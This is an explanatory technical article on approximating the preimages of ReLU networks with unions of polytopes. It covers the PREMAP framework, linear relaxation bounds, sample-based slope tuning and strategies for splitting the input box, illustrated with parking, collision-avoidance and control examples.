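# Input and ReLU splitting in neural network preimage approximation

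## What is a preimage approximation, and why compute one?

The preimage of a set of outputs under a neural network is the set of inputs that the network maps into it. For a network that steers a vehicle, the preimage of "turn left" is the set of inputs for which the network outputs a left turn. Computing the exact preimage usually takes too much computation, so a preimage approximation describes it with explicit geometric regions that either lie inside it or contain it. This is part of neural network verification, in which researchers prove statements about every input in a region instead of testing a sample. Most of the methods split the problem into pieces, and much of the computation they need depends on where they split it.

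### Definitions

The networks in question are feed-forward ReLU networks. Layer $i$ of such a network multiplies the values it receives by a weight matrix and adds a bias,

$$z^{(i)} = W^{(i)} a^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)},$$

and then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $a^{(i)} = \max(z^{(i)}, 0)$, to each entry. An entry of $z^{(i)}$ is the pre-activation of one neuron: the neuron outputs it if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. The final outputs $y = f(x)$ of a classifier or controller are scores, and the largest score determines the label or the action.

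The problem also needs an input region and an output region. The input region $C$ is a box, with one interval for each input feature. The output region $O$ is a list of linear inequalities on the scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PREMAP*, the main framework for this task, use a parking problem as their running example. A 2 × 2 square holds four parking lots, one in each quadrant, and a network with two inputs and four outputs classifies positions by lot. "The output is lot 1" then amounts to three inequalities, $y_1 - y_2 \ge 0$, $y_1 - y_3 \ge 0$ and $y_1 - y_4 \ge 0$. The preimage, restricted to the box, is

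$$f_C^{-1}(O) = \{x \in C : f(x) \in O\}.$$

If training had gone perfectly, the preimage would be exactly the quadrant of lot 1. But the preimage describes the network as trained, so any errors near the lot's boundaries affect its shape. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska, 2025), which covers the revised version, PREMAP2, uses the same set-up.

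An under-approximation is a set that lies inside the preimage, and an over-approximation is a set that contains it. Both are usually unions of polytopes, which are bounded regions defined by finitely many linear inequalities. One polytope is seldom enough because polytopes are convex, while a preimage may be non-convex and even consist of separate parts, as Hess and Feuerriegel (2026) point out in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*. If the polytopes do not overlap, their union is disjoint and its volume is the sum of their volumes.

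The measure of quality is coverage, the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the preimage. It is at most 1 for an under-approximation and at least 1 for an over-approximation, and in practice the volumes are estimated by sampling. Coverage matters because a valid approximation can be trivial. The empty set is a valid under-approximation of any preimage, with coverage 0, and the entire input box is always a valid over-approximation. The input box can even meet a coverage target. In one test on images of handwritten digits, where the pixels in a central 10 × 10 patch could change arbitrarily, Zhang and colleagues found that the whole input region already met their usual over-approximation target of 1.25, and they had to tighten the target to 1.1.

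The choice between an under-approximation and an over-approximation depends on which error is tolerable. Every point in an under-approximation provably gives an output in $O$, so it is the right kind to use when the network must be guaranteed correct on a set of inputs. Its volume is a lower bound on the volume of the preimage, so it can also prove claims such as "the output is right on at least 90% of this region". *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) explains that an over-approximation cannot give these guarantees, because it may include inputs with wrong outputs. The paper tests an aircraft collision avoidance network in a scenario where the correct advisory is "clear of conflict". After 5.6 seconds, an under-approximation of 6 polytopes filled 90.8% of the input region, enough to meet the required 90%.

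Proving that a state is safe requires an over-approximation instead. In backward reachability analysis, $O$ represents what the controlled system should avoid, and the aim is to find every state from which the system could reach it. An over-approximation includes all of these states, so any state outside it is safe. INVPROP, a method by Kotha and colleagues, computes over-approximations for this purpose and for detecting inputs unlike the training data.

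Over- and under-approximations can be converted into each other by taking complements. If a region over-approximates the inputs that lead to a wrong output, the rest of the box under-approximates the inputs that lead to a right one. Zhang and colleagues did this to get under-approximations from INVPROP for a comparison. The result is the complement of a union of polytopes, which is less convenient than a list of disjoint polytopes.

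### Preimages and ordinary verification

A standard verifier takes the same network, box and output region and checks whether $f(x) \in O$ for all $x$ in $C$. It returns yes, no, or "unknown" if it runs out of time. Zhang and colleagues ran PREMAP on four problems alongside α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, in 2022. Two of the problems concern Cartpole, where a small network pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. The other two concern a classifier for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with a bound on how much each pixel may change.

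| Input region | α,β-CROWN | Time (s) | PREMAP polytopes | Coverage | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, angular velocity −1.642 to −1.546 | yes | 3.3 | 1 | 100% | 1.1 |
| Cartpole, angular velocity −1.642 to 0 | no | 6.9 | 2 | 94.9% | 3.6 |
| MNIST, pixel change up to 0.026 | yes | 3.4 | 1 | 100% | 2.6 |
| MNIST, pixel change up to 0.04 | unknown | 267.1 | 2 | 100% | 3.0 |

The second row shows the difference best. The "no" is correct, but it would be correct whether the controller fails almost everywhere in the region or only in one corner. PREMAP's two polytopes cover a part of the region where the output is certain to be correct. The 94.9% is a share of the preimage, not of the region. To find how much of the region is safe, one would have to multiply it by the preimage's share of the region, which the comparison doesn't include.

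In the last row, every input inside the two polytopes has a proven label, but the claim that they fill the region rests on sampled points, so a small part that no sample hit could lie outside them. PREMAP therefore leaves open the yes-or-no question on which the verifier timed out, but it proved a weaker result in about a hundredth of the time, and that result would be enough for many purposes. Four problems are too few to show how often this happens.

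One could try to recover the same information by dividing the input space into small cells and running a verifier on each. *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a 2020 workshop paper by Matoba and Fleuret, examines the error this introduces for a network that issues turning advisories from the relative position and angle of two aircraft. Earlier work had verified this network by dividing its three-dimensional state space into cells. A cell that straddles the boundary between two advisories has to count for both, so the analysis treats some impossible manoeuvres as possible. With 40 divisions per dimension, at least 5.1% of the cells straddle a boundary. With 200 divisions, or eight million cells, the figure is still 1.0%. The error compounds because each wrongly included state leads to further wrongly included states at the next time step. The preimage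 of each advisory has no such cells, because its boundary is the network's decision boundary.

Preimage approximations are also useful for finding whole regions where a network fails. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that developers learn little about where a network goes wrong from an isolated counterexample, but can use the whole set of unsafe inputs to guide debugging, choose new training data and design recovery behaviour. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) follows this approach, adding an approximate enumeration of unsafe regions to the training loop of networks that serve as safety certificates. Outside safety, Hess and Feuerriegel mention inverse design, where an engineer wants all the designs that meet a performance target so they can pick the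 cheapest.

### The cost of the exact preimage

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. If the sign of every neuron's pre-activation is fixed, each ReLU outputs either zero or its input unchanged. The network is then a single linear function plus a constant, and the condition $f(x) \in O$ becomes a list of linear inequalities on the input. The exact preimage is therefore a finite union of polytopes, with at most one for each pattern of active and inactive neurons.

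Matoba and Fleuret compute this union by working backwards from the output. Passing a polytope back through a linear layer takes one substitution and gives one polytope. A ReLU layer with $n$ neurons is the expensive part. Let $\nu$ be a vector of zeros and ones that marks which neurons are active. Then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}^{-1}(\{y : Ay \le c\}) = \bigcup_{\nu \in \{0,1\}^n} \{z : A\,\mathrm{diag}(\nu)\,z \le c,\ \mathrm{diag}(\nu)\,z \ge 0,\ \mathrm{diag}(1-\nu)\,z \le 0\}.$$

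For each pattern, the coordinates marked active must be non-negative, the others must be non-positive, and the old inequalities must hold with the inactive coordinates set to zero. There are $2^n$ patterns, and each resulting polytope must go back through the earlier layers in the same way. In the worst case, the work grows as 2 to the power of the total number of neurons. Real networks require less work because most patterns do not occur for any input, but a program still has to find out which ones do.

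The PREMAP paper reports timings for the exact method on very small networks: a parking network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 20 neurons, and the nine networks of VCAS, a vertical collision avoidance system for aircraft, each with one hidden layer of 21 neurons. The exact preimage for parking had 13 polytopes on average and took about 3,175 seconds to compute. For VCAS it had 131 polytopes and took about 6,363 seconds. The exact preimages for the four parking lots had between 7 and 20 polytopes each, but all took between 3,111 and 3,207 seconds. This suggests that nearly all the time goes into checking candidate activation patterns, of which 20 neurons allow about a million. PREMAP's under-approximations of the same sets reached an average coverage of 0.945 for parking with 4 polytopes in 1.1 seconds, and 0.908 for VCAS with 15 polytopes in 10.8 seconds. The exact method could not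 run on the Cartpole controller, which has two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

Marzari and colleagues recall that exact preimage computation is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Nobody knows an efficient general method for that task, so better programming can help only so far. The number of splits can grow exponentially in the worst case, whether one splits the input or the network's non-linearities. Approximation reduces this difficulty but does not remove it. Marzari and colleagues also observe that no theorem bounds in advance how much work a sound method needs to reach a given coverage, so the method has to keep refining its approximation and estimating the coverage reached so far.

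Another approach, from Marzari and colleagues, accepts regions that may contain a small fraction of inputs outside the preimage. It puts a statistical bound on that fraction but gives up the strict guarantee of an under-approximation. Hess and Feuerriegel instead replace the ordinary network with a predictor built so that its preimages are unions of ellipsoids. Computing the exact preimage then takes little computation, but this doesn't help someone who wants to know what an already trained ReLU network does.

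### Linear relaxation, and the reason for splitting

Sound approximation methods such as PREMAP use a linear relaxation instead of enumerating patterns. They bound each ReLU between two straight lines. If the pre-activation $z$ of a neuron is known to lie between $l$ and $u$ on some region of inputs, there are three cases.

- Inactive, $u \le 0$: the output is exactly 0.
- Active, $l \ge 0$: the output is exactly $z$.
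- Unstable, $l < 0 < u$: both signs are possible, and the output satisfies

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(z, 0) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line is the chord that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid, which leaves a free parameter to tune. Only unstable neurons introduce error. Substituting these lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input, gives linear lower and upper bounds on the whole network,

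$$\underline{A}x + \underline{b} \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \overline{A}x + \overline{b},$$

valid for every $x$ in the region. Applied to the inequalities that define $O$, such bounds yield a polytope of inputs. The computation is fast, and the polytope can be poor, because the errors of many unstable neurons pile up on the way back.

The size of each error depends on $l$ and $u$. At $z = 0$ the true output is 0 and the chord's value is $-ul/(u-l)$, which is 0.75 for bounds of −1 and 3 and 0.33 for bounds of −0.5 and 1. The gap shrinks as the bounds narrow and disappears once the interval no longer straddles zero.

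Splitting can raise coverage even in a network of one neuron. Let the input $x$ run from −1 to 3, let $f(x) = \max(x, 0)$, and let the output region be $f(x) \le 1$. The preimage is the interval from −1 to 1. The relaxation bounds $f$ from above by the chord $3(x+1)/4$, which is at most 1 only up to $x = 1/3$, so the under-approximation covers two thirds of the preimage. Now split the input interval at its midpoint, $x = 1$. On the left piece, the neuron's bounds are −1 and 1, and the new chord $(x+1)/2$ is at most 1 everywhere. On the right piece, the neuron is active and the relaxation is exact. Coverage rises to 1. Splitting at $x = 0$, where the neuron switches, also gives a coverage of 1, because the neuron is then stable on both sides.

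These two cuts are the simplest instances of the two kinds of split. Input splitting cuts a box in two along one input feature, which can narrow the bounds of many neurons at once. ReLU splitting divides a region by the sign of one unstable neuron's pre-activation, which always removes that neuron's error. For both kinds, Zhang and colleagues prove that the under-approximating polytopes of the two pieces together contain the polytope of the undivided piece, so a split never reduces the covered volume. The proof does not account for the stochastic optimisation that PREMAP uses to tune its bounds. A badly placed cut can also add a polytope and the time to compute it without increasing the covered volume.

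## How do linear bounds on a network become a polytope of inputs?

After a split, PREMAP runs the same routine on each of the two pieces. The routine takes a region of inputs and a list of output inequalities, and returns a single polytope. How much a split improves the approximation depends on how well these polytopes fit the preimage, so it helps to see first how the routine works on one undivided region.

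### From output inequalities to half-spaces

Write the $K$ inequalities that define $O$ as $c_i^\top y + d_i \ge 0$. For the comparison of lot 1 with lot $i$ in the parking task, $c_i$ has a 1 in the first position and a −1 in position $i$, and $d_i$ is 0. Zhang and colleagues attach each inequality to the end of the network as one more linear layer, which gives $K$ functions with a single output each,

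$$g_i(x) = c_i^\top f(x) + d_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, K.$$

An input in $C$ belongs to the preimage exactly when all the $g_i(x)$ are non-negative.

One could also bound each score separately and subtract the bounds, but the result would be looser. Let $a = \max(x, 0)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and let the two scores be $y_1 = a + 1$ and $y_2 = a$. Their difference is always 1. With the extra layer, the two copies of $a$ cancel before relaxation, so the bound on the difference is exactly 1. Bounding $y_1$ from below and $y_2$ from above relaxes the same neuron twice in opposite directions, and the largest difference this can guarantee over the whole interval is 1/2.

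The next step is a backward pass from $g_i$ to the input. At each stage, the pass holds a linear expression in the outputs of some ReLU layer, and this expression lies below $g_i$ everywhere in the region. The pass then replaces every unstable neuron by one of its two lines, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient. If the coefficient is positive, a smaller neuron output makes the expression smaller, so the lower line with slope $\alpha$ is the safe choice. If the coefficient is negative, the safe choice is the upper line, the chord. The expression is now linear in the pre-activations, and substituting $z = Wa + b$ makes it linear in the outputs of the layer before. At the input, the pass ends with

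$$\underline{g}_i(x) = \underline{w}_i^\top x + \underline{b}_i \;\le\; g_i(x) \qquad \text{for all } x \in C.$$

Swapping the roles of the two lines gives an upper bound $\overline{g}_i$. The lines depend on each neuron's pre-activation bounds $l$ and $u$, which a similar pass starting at the neuron instead of at $g_i$ can compute. Only the two lines are specific to ReLU, so the construction also works for other activation functions with known linear bounds.

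A verifier would now minimise $\underline{g}_i$ over the box, which only takes picking the worse end of each input interval, and keep the resulting number. A preimage method keeps the function. The points where $\underline{g}_i(x) \ge 0$ form a half-space, and intersecting the $K$ half-spaces with the box gives a polytope:

$$\underline{T} = \{x \in C : \underline{g}_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for all } i\}, \qquad \overline{T} = \{x \in C : \overline{g}_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for all } i\}.$$

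The program stores each polytope as a list of inequalities. For an MNIST classifier with 784 pixels and ten labels, the list has nine half-space constraints and two limits per pixel. Listing the corners would be impractical, because the box formed by the pixel limits can alone have $2^{784}$ of them.

If the region of interest is a polytope other than a box, Zhang and colleagues enclose it in a box, run the same passes on the box, and add the region's own inequalities to the list.

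### Why lower bounds go inside and upper bounds outside

The proof takes two lines. If $x$ is in $\underline{T}$, then $0 \le \underline{g}_i(x) \le g_i(x)$ for every $i$, so $f(x)$ is in $O$. If $x$ is in $C$ and $f(x)$ is in $O$, then $0 \le g_i(x) \le \overline{g}_i(x)$ for every $i$, so $x$ is in $\overline{T}$. Therefore

$$\underline{T} \;\subseteq\; f_C^{-1}(O) \;\subseteq\; \overline{T}.$$

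The restriction to $C$ is necessary because the linear bounds may not hold outside the region for which the pass computed them. The proof does not depend on how tight the bounds are. A loose relaxation gives a small $\underline{T}$ or a large $\overline{T}$, but both are still valid approximations.

In two extreme cases, the polytopes give a yes-or-no answer, as ordinary verification does. If every $\underline{g}_i$ is non-negative on the whole box, $\underline{T}$ is the box and the property holds throughout it. If some $\overline{g}_i$ is negative on the whole box, $\overline{T}$ is empty and no input in the box produces an output in $O$.

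### The parking example in numbers

Zhang and colleagues work this out for a parking network with two hidden layers of ten neurons. The input region is the full 2 × 2 square, and they give the unit square $[0,1] \times [0,1]$ as the true preimage of "lot 1". The lower bounds for the comparisons with lots 2 and 3 are

$$\underline{g}_2(x) = -4.12x_1 + x_2 + 2.98, \qquad \underline{g}_3(x) = 0.33x_1 - x_2 + 0.63.$$

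The paper leaves out the lower bound for lot 4. At the centre of the unit square, $(0.5, 0.5)$, the two bounds are 1.42 and 0.295. Both are positive, so the network provably scores lot 1 above lots 2 and 3 there. At $(0.95, 0.2)$, the second bound is 0.74, but the first is −0.73. The network may well label this point correctly, but the first linear bound is too low to prove it.

These two half-spaces and the edges of the box enclose an area of about 0.64. The missing bound could only reduce this area, so the coverage is at most 64%. The half-spaces cut off two wedges of the unit square that splitting must recover: one along the top, 0.37 high at the left edge, and one along the right side, 0.28 wide at the bottom.

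The upper bounds for the same network are

$$\begin{aligned}\overline{g}_2(x) &= -12.23x_1 - x_2 + 15.18,\\ \overline{g}_3(x) &= -0.01x_1 - x_2 + 1.18,\\ \overline{g}_4(x) &= -1.06x_1 - x_2 + 2.24.\end{aligned}$$

They enclose an area of about 1.39, so the over-approximation has a coverage of 1.39. It contains $(0.95, 0.2)$, as it must, but also $(1.1, 0.5)$, which is outside the unit square. At $(1.5, 0.5)$ the first bound is −3.67, so the network cannot assign that position to lot 1. Neither polytope determines the label in the band between them, which extends to both sides of the true boundary.

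### Tuning the slopes for volume

The only free parameters in these bounds are the slopes $\alpha$ of the unstable neurons' lower lines. A neuron's lower line matches the ReLU for negative pre-activations when $\alpha = 0$ and for positive ones when $\alpha = 1$. Each of the $K$ constraints has its own set of slopes, so tuning them can tilt and shift each half-space separately.

Verifiers also tune these slopes, to raise the worst-case output $\min_{x \in C} \underline{g}_i(x)$. Raising it to zero proves the property. The worst-case output is the wrong target for a preimage, as an example with one neuron shows. Let $g(x) = \max(x, 0) - 1$ on the interval from −1 to 3. The preimage of $g(x) \ge 0$ is the interval from 1 to 3. The neuron's coefficient is positive, so the lower bound is $\alpha x - 1$, which has its minimum of $-\alpha - 1$ at $x = -1$.

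| Slope | Lower bound | Worst case | Under-approximation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ | $-1$ | −1 | empty | 0 |
| $\alpha = 1/2$ | $x/2 - 1$ | −1.5 | 2 to 3 | 0.5 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | $x - 1$ | −2 | 1 to 3 | 1 |

The slope with the best worst-case bound gives an empty polytope, even though that bound equals the true minimum of $g$, while the slope with the poorest worst-case bound gives the exact preimage. Optimizing the worst case therefore conflicts with maximizing the polytope's volume, unless every constraint's worst case can reach zero. The polytope then fills the region, but a verifier would have been enough to show that the region lies inside the preimage. On regions only partly inside the preimage, which are the ones that need splitting, a method has to tune the slopes for volume.

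### A volume that gradients can improve

The exact volume of a polytope is expensive to compute, and the specialised tools for it don't lend themselves to gradient-based tuning. Zhang and colleagues therefore draw $N$ points uniformly from the region and count those that fall inside. A point is inside if its smallest bound is non-negative, so the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{vol}}(\underline{T}_\alpha) = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(C)}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\min_i \underline{g}_i(x_j, \alpha_i) \ge 0\right].$$

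Gradient descent can't optimize a sample count, because a small change in $\alpha$ usually moves no sample across the boundary. In the one-neuron example, every slope below 1/3 gives an empty polytope, so the count and its gradient are both 0, and gradient descent starting there would never change the slope.

Two replacements make the estimate smooth. First, a sigmoid, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$, takes the place of the indicator. It rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping at zero. Second, the minimum gives way to an expression built from the log-sum-exp function, $\mathrm{LSE}(t_1, \dots, t_K) = \log \sum_i e^{t_i}$, which is a smooth stand-in for the maximum. Since the minimum of some numbers is the negative of the maximum of their negatives, the smooth minimum is $-\mathrm{LSE}(-\underline{g}_1, \dots, -\underline{g}_K)$. It never exceeds the true minimum and falls short of it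 by at most $\log K$. The objective becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(C)}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sigma\!\left(-\mathrm{LSE}\big(-\underline{g}_1(x_j, \alpha_1), \dots, -\underline{g}_K(x_j, \alpha_K)\big)\right) = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(C)}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{1 + \sum_i e^{-\underline{g}_i(x_j, \alpha_i)}}.$$

The form on the right follows from the definitions of the two functions. In that form, a violated constraint adds a large exponential, which pushes the sample's term towards 0. If all the constraints hold by a wide margin, the term is close to 1.

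The smooth sum is a poor estimate of volume. With the two lower bounds from the parking example, $(0.5, 0.5)$ contributes 0.50 and $(0.95, 0.2)$ contributes 0.28, where the count would give 1 and 0. The sum also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every $g_i$ by ten leaves the polytope unchanged but brings the sigmoid much closer to a step. PREMAP goes back to counting when it estimates coverage. It uses the smooth sum only to find which direction to move the slopes, and this works even when the polytope is empty. In the one-neuron example at $\alpha = 0$, the sum's gradient is positive, so the search moves towards the slope of 1 that gives the exact preimage.

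The search uses projected gradient descent on the negative of the objective. Each step moves the slopes along the gradient and then clips them to the range from 0 to 1. For an over-approximation, the same formula with the upper bounds $\overline{g}_i$ estimates a volume to minimise. After a ReLU split, PREMAP also uses this objective to tune Lagrange multipliers.

Using random samples to tune the slopes does not weaken the guarantee, because the proof holds for any slopes between 0 and 1. An unrepresentative sample can reduce the volume of an under-approximation but cannot make it include a wrong input. PREMAP2 uses the same objective, and *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* warns that the slopes can overfit when a subregion contains few samples, suiting those points but not the subregion as a whole. PREMAP2 draws extra samples in such cases. It can also weight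 the samples so that tuning favours inputs that a user considers likely or dangerous.

### What tuning cannot do

For the parking task, Zhang and colleagues plot the bounding lines before and after tuning. The area inside the lines rises from about 0.60 to 0.65 for the under-approximation and falls from about 1.54 to 1.39 for the over-approximation. The ideal is 1 for both. The tuned lines are the same as those in the worked example, or very nearly so, so the wedges missing there remain after tuning. The gain is modest, although this is only one small network, and they say more generally that bounds can stay quite loose after optimisation.

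Part of the reason is that a polytope is convex and, apart from the sides of the box, has at most one face per output inequality. The Cartpole controller has two actions and therefore one inequality, so its under-approximation on any region is the part of the box on one side of a single hyperplane. If a preimage consists of two separate parts of equal volume, a single polytope inside it must lie in one of them, so it covers at most half the preimage. A single over-approximating polytope must contain every line segment between the two parts.

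The parking result arises because each linear bound has to hold on the entire input region, not because polytopes are convex. The unit square is itself a polytope, so half-spaces could match its edges. To prove that a point near $(0.95, 0.2)$ belongs to lot 1, $\underline{g}_2$ would have to be higher there. But the same linear function must also stay below $g_2$ in the far corners of the region, where the true score difference may bend in other directions.

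In one dimension, we can show that this is a hard limit. Take the earlier example from the introduction to linear relaxation, $g(x) = 1 - \max(x, 0)$ on the interval from −1 to 3, whose preimage runs from −1 to 1. The neuron has a negative coefficient, so the lower bound uses the chord and has no slope to tune. Changing the relaxation wouldn't help, because any linear lower bound must be at most 1 at $x = -1$ and at most −2 at $x = 3$. It therefore lies on or below the line through those two points, $(1 - 3x)/4$, which turns negative at $x = 1/3$. So a single linear bound on this interval can cover at most two thirds of the preimage. Splitting the interval at $x = 1$ reached full coverage because the bound on the left piece no longer has to satisfy the condition at $x = 3$.

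## How does cutting the input box improve coverage?

Cutting the input box helps because each linear bound then has to hold only on a smaller region. One cut is rarely enough, but cutting along every feature would take far too long. Bisecting a box once along each of its $d$ features gives $2^d$ pieces, which is 256 for a controller with eight inputs and a 237-digit number for a 784-pixel image. PREMAP therefore cuts one piece at a time, using one rule to choose the piece and another to choose the feature to cut along.

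### The refinement loop

The loop keeps a priority queue, a list of subregions sorted by how much work each still needs. With input splitting, the loop runs as follows.

1. Compute one polytope for the whole input box and put the box in the queue.
2. Take out the subregion with the highest priority.
3. Choose a feature and cut the subregion in two along it.
4. Compute a new polytope for each half, as described in the previous section.
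5. Give each half a priority and put both in the queue.
6. Stop if the total volume of the polytopes has reached the target or the number of iterations has reached its limit. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The priority of a subregion is the estimated volume that its polytope still gets wrong. To estimate it for an under-approximation, Zhang and colleagues draw $N$ random points from the subregion $C'$ and compute

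$$\mathrm{Priority}(C') = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(C')}{N}\Big(\#\{j : f(x_j) \in O\} - \#\{j : x_j \in \underline{T}\}\Big).$$

The first count is the number of points in the preimage, and the second is the number in the polytope. Since the polytope lies inside the preimage, their difference is the number of preimage points that the polytope misses. For an over-approximation, the two counts swap places, and the difference is the number of points the polytope wrongly includes.

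A subregion's priority is the volume of the preimage that its polytope misses, rather than the percentage. Suppose one subregion has volume 0.5, with 60% of its points in the preimage and 50% in the polytope. Its priority is 0.05. Another has volume 0.01 and an empty polytope, with 90% of its points in the preimage. Its priority is 0.009, so the loop cuts the larger subregion first, even though its polytope already covers five sixths of the preimage there.

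A network with one neuron can illustrate the whole loop. Let $g(x) = 1 - \max(x, 0)$ on the interval from −1 to 4, so the preimage of $g(x) \ge 0$ runs from −1 to 1. Each cut splits a piece at its midpoint.

| Cuts | Pieces | Under-approximation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 4 | −1 to 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 1 | −1 to 1.5, 1.5 to 4 | −1 to 0.67 | 0.833 |
| 2 | −1 to 0.25, 0.25 to 1.5, 1.5 to 4 | −1 to 1 | 1 |

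After the first cut, the right piece contains no part of the preimage, so its priority is 0 and the loop never returns to it. The left piece still misses a length of 0.33, so the loop makes the second cut there. With a target coverage of 0.75, the loop would have stopped one cut earlier.

The preimage's volume is unknown, so the program estimates it by sampling and multiplies the estimate by the desired coverage to get a target volume. A finished run usually ends slightly above the target because the last cut can add more volume than needed.

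In their 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested how much the priority rule contributes by replacing it with a random choice of subregion. Across five tasks, the random version needed an average of 246 polytopes and 243 seconds, compared with 52 polytopes and 60 seconds with priorities. These averages understate the difference, because on the hardest task the random version hit its iteration limit at a coverage of 0.618, short of the 0.75 target. Sample size also mattered, because volume estimates from fewer points were noisier and led to less useful cuts. On the Cartpole controller, the number of polytopes fell as the sample size grew and levelled off at about 10,000 points.

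### Why the loop can stop at any time

Each split replaces one subregion with its two halves, so the subregions in the queue always fill the input box without overlapping. Each subregion has its own polytope. In an under-approximation, every polytope is guaranteed to lie inside the preimage, so their union does too. In an over-approximation, each polytope is guaranteed to contain the part of the preimage in its subregion. Because the subregions fill the box, the union of these polytopes contains the whole preimage.

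The polytopes are valid after any number of splits, including none. This makes PREMAP an anytime algorithm, which a user can interrupt and still keep a valid result. Running it longer improves coverage. The random samples affect the order of the cuts and when the loop stops, but they can't make a polytope invalid.

A user who wants a shorter description can delete any polytope from an under-approximation and lose only coverage, but deleting a non-empty polytope from an over-approximation may remove part of the preimage. The over-approximation would then no longer be guaranteed to contain the whole preimage.

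### What a cut along one feature does

Input splitting cuts a box at the midpoint of one feature's interval. If feature $i$ runs from $\underline{x}_i$ to $\overline{x}_i$, one half covers the values up to $(\underline{x}_i + \overline{x}_i)/2$ and the other covers the values above it. All other intervals stay the same. Both halves are boxes, so the routine that computes polytopes needs no changes.

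The polytopes are also disjoint without extra work, because each one's inequalities already include the limits of its own box. After a cut at $x_2 = 0.5$, one polytope has the inequality $x_2 \le 0.5$ and the other has $x_2 \ge 0.5$. They can share points only on the cutting plane, which has no volume, so the program can add their volumes.

Zhang and colleagues plot an example of this cut from the parking task, in the unit square of lot 1. Before the cut, the comparison with lot 3 gives the constraint $x_2 \le 0.34x_1 + 0.60$, which removes a wedge 0.40 high at the left edge of the square. After the cut, the constraint on the upper half is $x_2 \le 0.14x_1 + 0.83$, and the wedge is only 0.17 high. On the lower half, the comparison removes nothing, because every point there is far enough from lot 3. The cut raises the area enclosed by the plotted lines from about 0.60 to about 0.84. Tuning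 the slopes without a cut raised it only to 0.65.

A cut in one feature tightens the bounds of many neurons at the same time. For a neuron in the first hidden layer with weights $w_i$, the pre-activation varies over a box by

$$u - l = \sum_i |w_i|\,(\overline{x}_i - \underline{x}_i).$$

Halving the interval of feature $i$ reduces this range by $|w_i|(\overline{x}_i - \underline{x}_i)/2$ for every neuron that has a non-zero weight on the feature. Some of these neurons become stable, and the others have a smaller relaxation error. The ranges in later layers then narrow too.

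Cutting at the midpoint is simple but not always best. In the one-neuron example above, a single cut at $x = 0$ would have given full coverage, while cutting at midpoints took two cuts. PREMAP searches for which feature to cut, but not for where to cut it.

### Choosing the feature

The simplest rule is to cut the box's longest edge, which belongs to the feature with the widest interval. This requires no extra computation, but it ignores the network. Suppose a neuron has weight 0.1 on a feature that spans 4 units and weight 2 on a feature that spans 1 unit. Halving the longer edge reduces the neuron's range by 0.2, while halving the shorter one reduces it by 1. The choice also depends on each feature's units unless the features are on a common scale.

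In 2023, Zhang and colleagues used a greedy rule based on volume instead. For each feature, the program tries the cut, computes the polytopes of both halves, and estimates their total volume. It keeps the cut with the largest total. The table compares this rule with cutting the longest edge at the same target coverage. The Lunarlander controller lands a spacecraft, and the Dubinsrejoin controller steers an aircraft back into formation with a leader.

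| Task | Longest edge: polytopes | Time (s) | Largest volume: polytopes | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.7 |
| VCAS | 72 | 30.8 | 13 | 13.6 |
| Cartpole | 34 | 12.3 | 32 | 17.2 |
| Lunarlander | 238 | 119.7 | 130 | 154.9 |
| Dubinsrejoin | 105 | 65.9 | 83 | 112.0 |
| Average | 91 | 45.9 | 52 | 59.7 |

The greedy rule never needed more polytopes than the longest-edge rule, but it took longer on all three controllers because it tries every feature before each cut. With eight inputs, the program computes 16 candidate polytopes to make one cut. On Dubinsrejoin, the greedy rule took 1.35 seconds per polytope in the final result, against 0.63 for the longest-edge rule, even though the candidates run in parallel. On these controllers, the greedy rule was better for producing a compact description, and the longest-edge rule was better for reaching the target quickly.

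Early in a run, the volume rule can also fail to distinguish between features. The linear bounds on a large region can be so loose that every candidate polytope is empty, and all the features then score 0.

A small example with three features shows how this happens. Let

$$g(x) = 1 - 3|x_1| - 2|x_2|$$

on the box where all three features run from −1 to 1. A ReLU network can compute $|x_1|$ exactly as $\max(x_1, 0) + \max(-x_1, 0)$. The third feature has no effect on the output. On the whole box, the chords of the two neurons for $x_1$ add up to the constant 1, and so do those for $x_2$. The lower bound on $g$ is therefore $1 - 3 - 2 = -4$ everywhere, although the preimage fills a twelfth of the box. Cutting $x_1$ at 0 makes its two neurons stable, so the term $3|x_1|$ becomes exact, and likewise for $x_2$.

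| Cut along | Lower bound on both halves | Volume of polytopes | Average of $\sigma$(bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $-1 - 3\lvert x_1\rvert$ | 0 | 0.098 |
| $x_2$ | $-2 - 2\lvert x_2\rvert$ | 0 | 0.054 |
| $x_3$ | $-4$ | 0 | 0.018 |

No single cut produces a non-empty polytope, so the three possible cuts tie under the volume rule, but a wrong choice increases the number of cuts needed. Cutting along $x_1$ and then along $x_2$ in each half gives the exact preimage with three cuts and four polytopes. If the first cut is along $x_3$, the original problem remains in both halves, so the exact preimage takes seven cuts and eight polytopes.

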